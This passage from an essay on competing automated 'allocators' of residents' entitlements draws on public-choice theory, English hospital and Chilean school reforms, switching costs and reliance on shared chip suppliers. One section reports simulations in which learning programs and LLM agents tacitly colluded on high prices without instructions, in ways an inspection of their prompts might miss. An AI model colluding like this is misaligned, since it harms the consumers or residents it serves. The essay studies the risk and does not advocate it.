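When a resident leaves, the allocator's loss also depends on its margin, the difference between what it receives for her and what it spends on her, as it does with migrants who take an entitlement abroad. If it receives 10 a year for someone who needs constant nursing and spends 14, it gains 4 a year when she leaves. The rule therefore gives the most leverage to people who need the least care, unless the entitlement rises with need.

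Choosing between allocators lets residents influence how an allocator spends their share, but not the size of the share. A single body sets that size, so if it cuts everyone from 10 to 5, residents get 5 whichever allocator they choose.

### Governments that compete for residents

Most of the theory concerns local governments. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that households show which public services they want by moving to the town that provides them, much as shoppers show what they want by buying it. He assumed that there were many towns, that households knew what each offered and could move freely, and that no town's services affected its neighbours. He also assumed that people lived on dividends, so no job tied them to a place. This looked artificial in 1956, but something like it would hold in the automated economy. In Tiebout's model, small towns tried to attract newcomers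 because more residents spread the cost of services. People without incomes could not share that cost unless they brought an entitlement with them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a "framework for utopia", in which people may found any sort of community and anyone may leave. To explain why communities would treat members well, he imagined them bidding for each person, up to the value she added for the other members. But nobody would bid for a person who added nothing, unless she too brought an entitlement.

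Buchanan (1996), in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, applied the idea to federal states. He argued that politics is coercive because everyone in a political unit has to live with the same decisions, and that people can escape them only if a constitution deliberately provides a way out. He wanted a central government to keep the borders between provinces open while the provinces did nearly everything else. Only a few people would need to be ready to move, because a province that treated everyone well enough to keep those few would also protect people who would never think of leaving.

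Buchanan also thought rivals mattered to people who could not move, an effect he called "virtual exit". Central and Eastern Europeans could see how people lived in the West, and he believed this did much to bring about the revolutions of 1989 to 1991. He asked readers to imagine how much safer the communist governments would have been if all of Europe had been communist. If residents could see that another allocator rehoused families within a month, they would find it harder to believe that a two-year wait was unavoidable. Such comparisons may be the best answer to the acceptance that Laurin and colleagues found among people who thought they could not leave.

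People might not want to switch allocators for every good at once. In the 1990s the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions", each of which would perform one task, such as running schools or supplying water, over whatever area suited that task. Citizens or whole communities could join and leave each one separately, and members would pay taxes to it and vote on how to run it. With allocators organized this way, a resident could change clinics and keep her flat. Each allocator would also control only one part of her life, which would limit its power to punish her.

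Schoppa points out that people act together more readily where neighbours have known one another for years, and that these ties weaken when people come and go. Households that move to get the services they prefer, as in Tiebout's model, would keep breaking these ties, but a resident who could change allocators without moving house, for example by switching clinics, would still know the people next door.

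In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the political theorist Mark Warren defends exit on democratic grounds. He argues that rights to leave can empower people with little effort on their part, particularly people without a voice. Everyone can speak in a town meeting, but as a political unit grows, people need more education, time and organization to make themselves heard, and those who have little of these usually stay silent. Rich people already buy their way out of bad public services, so Warren wants governments to give everyone the same choice, for example through school vouchers.

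Schoppa replies that no health-care provider depends much on any one subscriber, especially if another takes her place. Governments in England and Chile have tried large-scale schemes in which funding follows the person.

### Hospitals in England

The English National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and treats patients free of charge. Until 2006 family doctors usually sent patients to the local hospital. From January 2006 they had to offer a choice of several hospitals, and from 2008 patients could choose any hospital that met NHS standards. The government had meanwhile begun to pay hospitals a fixed national price for each treatment, so hospitals received more money if they attracted more patients but could compete only on quality. Economic theory predicts that hospitals will then improve as long as the margin, the price minus the cost of treating one more patient, is positive.

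Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, studied about 433,000 heart-attack patients between 2002 and 2008. People having a heart attack rarely choose a hospital, so a good hospital's results do not suffer merely because sicker patients seek it out. Before the reform, death rates fell at about the same speed whether patients had several hospitals within reach or few. Afterwards they fell faster where hospitals had more competition. Going from two equal hospitals to four went with an extra fall of 0.39 percentage points a year, when about 14 percent of patients died within 30 days.

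Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, reached a similar result with different methods. After the reform, better hospitals gained more patients, and those patients travelled further. Where hospitals faced more competition, deaths fell and patients went home sooner, without higher spending. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes the version published in 2013, in which heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. People who lived near only one hospital mostly missed these gains.

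Hospitals do not compete for heart-attack patients, who arrive by ambulance, so both studies assume that competition for planned operations improved the whole hospital. The assumption is plausible because managers could lose their jobs over poor results, and better-run hospitals had fewer heart-attack deaths. But Allyson Pollock and her colleagues disputed the conclusion in Queen Mary University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*, saying that Cooper's study did not prove that choice had affected death rates. A commentator at the Health Foundation, a British charity, thought the English studies were as rigorous as they could be but limited by their reliance on routine administrative records.

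Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues (2014), in *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*, followed patients from 2002 to 2011 and let the estimated effect of having rivals vary by year. At the start, heart-attack and hip-fracture patients were more likely to die in hospitals with more rivals. That disadvantage shrank over the period, but it began to shrink before patients gained more choice in 2006, and the trend showed no visible break then. Having rivals made no difference to stroke deaths in any year. The faster improvement that Cooper and colleagues found may therefore come from a harmful effect of rivals that was already fading before 2006.

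Gravelle and colleagues suspect that one reason was the growing share of hospital income that came from fixed prices rather than negotiated budgets, though they left this to be tested later. If they are right, patients benefited more from the change in how hospitals were paid than from the list of hospitals their doctor showed them.

The results for planned treatment, where hospitals do compete, are mixed. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, report that the reform saved lives among heart bypass patients. But Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals lowered the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. This is probably because the fixed price led to larger losses on these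 operations, so hospitals had no reason to attract more patients for them.

In the 1990s, when English hospitals competed on price as well as quality, heart-attack patients died more often where competition was stronger. Hospitals may have moved resources into shortening waiting times, which buyers could see more easily than death rates. Rival allocators would be similarly tempted to spend on things residents could easily compare, such as kitchen size, and save on things they could not, such as wiring safety.

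### Schools in Chile

In 1981 Chile's military government began to pay schools a fixed amount for each pupil, whether the town or a private operator ran them. More than a thousand private schools opened, and the share of children in private schools rose by about 20 percentage points. In 2006 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola compared about 150 municipalities, since private schools had grown much more in some than in others. They found no sign that choice had improved average test scores, reduced the number of pupils repeating a year or lengthened schooling. They found more sorting, because the best pupils in public schools had left for private ones.

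The payment was about the same for a poor child as for a rich one, and private schools could choose whom to admit. A school could therefore improve its results by admitting children who were easier to teach. This does not raise the national average, because another school loses those children. Many public schools also lost less money than the rule implied, because municipalities often received other funds to cover their deficits, as the Nigerian treasury had covered the railway's.

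Private schools did not open at random, so the comparison is uncertain. If they opened where public schools were already getting worse, the study would understate the benefit. The economist Francisco Gallego tried to avoid this problem by using the number of Catholic priests in an area in 1950 to predict where private schools would later open, and he found that competition raised test scores. In 2008 Chile began paying schools more for poor pupils, whose scores then rose, though researchers disagree about how much of the rise was due to the extra money.

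An allocator that already delivered to every household could predict each resident's costs better than a Chilean headteacher could predict a child's marks. Without refusing anyone, it could give worse service to people who cost more than the funding they brought, and wait for them to leave. Paying allocators more for residents with greater needs would remove the motive, but somebody would have to measure those needs, and the allocators would know far more about them than the body making the payments.

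### Who makes the resources move

In England the government held the money and paid a hospital after it had treated a patient, so a hospital could not keep the money for patients who went elsewhere. Making resources follow residents is much harder if the allocators already own the power stations, because someone must take back a share of the stations whenever residents leave.

Buchanan gave this job to a central government strong enough to overrule any province but with little other authority. He admitted that no existing state came close. In his view the United States had moved steadily away from this model, since the Civil War ended secession as a check on the federal government and the twentieth century weakened the states' constitutional protection. A body that could make any allocator give up its resources might be able to keep them for itself just as easily.

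A central holder could copy the English arrangement by releasing the resources a year at a time. An allocator could then keep a departed resident's share only by seizing it. But the central holder would have everything between releases, so it would be the sole supplier again, and elections or courts would have to control it.

Allocators could also enforce the rule against one another, since the one that gains a resident has a reason to demand what she is owed. This could work while roughly equal numbers moved each way, because an allocator that withheld payments would stop receiving them. It would fail when most people were leaving the same allocator, because that allocator would owe a great deal, expect little in return and have the least reason to pay.

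### The cost of switching

Changing allocators may be a nuisance even when everyone respects the rule, because the old one has information on a resident's medical history, which medicines made her ill and how she likes her flat kept. If she loses 0.1 to mistakes and wasted time when she switches, a rival's offer of 0.3 is worth only 0.2 to her, and her present allocator can let its service decline to that level before she leaves. It may treat newcomers generously and long-standing residents badly, as banks and telephone companies often do.

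Portable records would make it easier to switch allocators. Since 2018, European Union law has let people transfer the data they gave a company, or that its devices recorded about them, to another company in a machine-readable form. This right does not cover what the company inferred. An allocator's most useful knowledge may be inferred, such as a prediction that a resident will fall ill if her flat is damp. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o had a harder problem, because copying every conversation would not have preserved the companion.

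### Rivals that decline together

Hirschman thought that competition could suit bad suppliers. If several firms sell products with the same faults, each loses dissatisfied customers to the others but gains some of theirs, so no manager sees sales fall. Instead of complaining, customers keep looking for a better brand that does not exist. Hirschman suggested that they might do better with a monopoly, because they would at least know whom to blame. He gave the example of rival American trade unions in the early 1950s, whose raids on each other's members largely cancelled out before the two main federations merged.

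Two allocators with a million residents each could lose 50,000 a year to each other without either losing any resources. Schoppa's remark about a subscriber who is replaced by another would then apply to all 50,000. Because the total number of residents would stay the same, the problem would show only in how many people leave and why. Buchanan's virtual exit would not help either, since residents who compared the two allocators would see the same damp flats in both.

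A new allocator that offered something better would break the pattern, but it would need resources before it had residents. If the rules allowed it, residents could pledge their entitlements in advance, and the allocator could open once enough had signed.

### Collusion without an agreement

Allocators could also keep standards low on purpose. Suppose *n* of them have equal numbers of residents, and all make the same large margin by spending little. One that spent slightly more would attract everybody and collect the whole margin, which is *n* times its usual share, but only until the others matched it. Suppose that competition then destroyed the margin for good. If δ is the value of the next period's margin compared with this period's, keeping quiet pays as long as

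δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

For two allocators to keep standards low together, δ must be at least 0.5, and for ten it must be at least 0.9. Adding rivals may protect residents little if allocators respond to one another quickly, because a period lasts only as long as the response takes. If they respond within a day and value the future as someone earning 5 percent interest a year would, δ is about 0.9999, and several thousand allocators could keep standards low. Human cartels usually break down with far fewer members, because they misunderstand one another or cheat in secret. Automated allocators could be better at watching one another, and their residents would probably take longer than a day to move.

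Pricing software has already learned to behave this way in simulations. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

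Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer repeated the exercise with large language models in a paper first circulated in 2024. Their agents quickly reached high prices without instructions to collude, apparently in part to avoid a price war. Changes to the instructions that looked harmless substantially affected how high prices went. Simulated shops differ greatly from allocators that house people, and no regulator was watching these shops. But the experiments show that separate ownership does not guarantee competition, and that an inspector who searched the instructions for an order to collude might find none.

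Publishing what every allocator offers would help residents choose, but it would also help allocators watch one another. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing each firm's prices for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20 percent. An authority might do better to publish how residents fare, such as their health and how long they wait for repairs, and let allocators keep the terms they offer individuals private.

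### Merger and conquest

Residents could end up with a sole supplier again by choosing the best allocator. If nine people in ten join it and resources are divided by membership, it gets nine tenths of the resources. It can then do more research and improve faster, until the remaining tenth joins too. A limit on size would prevent this, but only by turning away people who had made a sensible choice.

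Rival allocators might also merge or fight. Nozick, in an earlier part of the same book, asked what would happen if private protection agencies competed within one territory. If the agencies fought, customers would abandon the one that lost. Agencies of equal strength would either divide the territory or agree to obey a common judge. Nozick concluded that in each case nearly everyone in an area would end up under a single system. He used the argument to explain how a state could arise without violating anybody's rights, but it is also a reason not to rely on rival allocators if they can use force. A strong outside enforcer could keep the peace between them, but it would then have the power that Buchanan wanted to limit.

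### Shared dependence on chips, energy and land

Two nominally rival allocators may depend on the same supplier. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes an AI industry in which one or a few firms control each of several layers. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, a handful of firms provide the leading models, and many applications depend on those models. Other large firms control the data a newcomer would need, or the phones and office software through which it would reach users.

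In one model, firms in a small country buy AI from a foreign monopolist, which can charge one fee for access and another for each use. If the government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other, so the government would have to regulate both.

The same thing could happen to entitlements. If every allocator receives 10 for a resident and spends 8 on her, the only maker of chips could charge each allocator 2 more. No allocator would fall behind its rivals, so no resident would have a reason to switch, and the margin that gave residents leverage would go to the chipmaker, which has no residents who could leave it. The owner of the power grid or the best farmland could do the same. A chipmaker could also put an allocator out of business by refusing to supply it, which would give the chipmaker more say than any constitution over who had a choice.

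### Models that anyone can copy

Of the inputs that allocators share, the AI model is the easiest for a new allocator to get without depending on a rival. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A new allocator could therefore start without buying access from a rival. Its services would depend partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

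Suppose the amount a system can produce from the same resources doubles every year. A newcomer using a model three months behind the leading allocator's would produce 84 percent as much, and one using a model a year behind would produce half as much. The leader could then keep almost 16 percent of what it produced for each resident in the first case, or almost half in the second, before the resident would do better by switching. The size of the gap therefore limits how badly the leader can treat people, provided that their entitlements follow them to the newcomer.

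The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different measure, at about three months on average in late 2025. Neither estimate covers unreleased models that companies use internally, so an allocator that kept its best system to itself could be further ahead than either estimate.

An open model also needs chips and electricity, which nobody can copy. The newcomer would also depend on the model's developer, which can't take back copies people already have but can stop publishing new versions. The newcomer would then fall further behind each month unless it could improve the model on its own.
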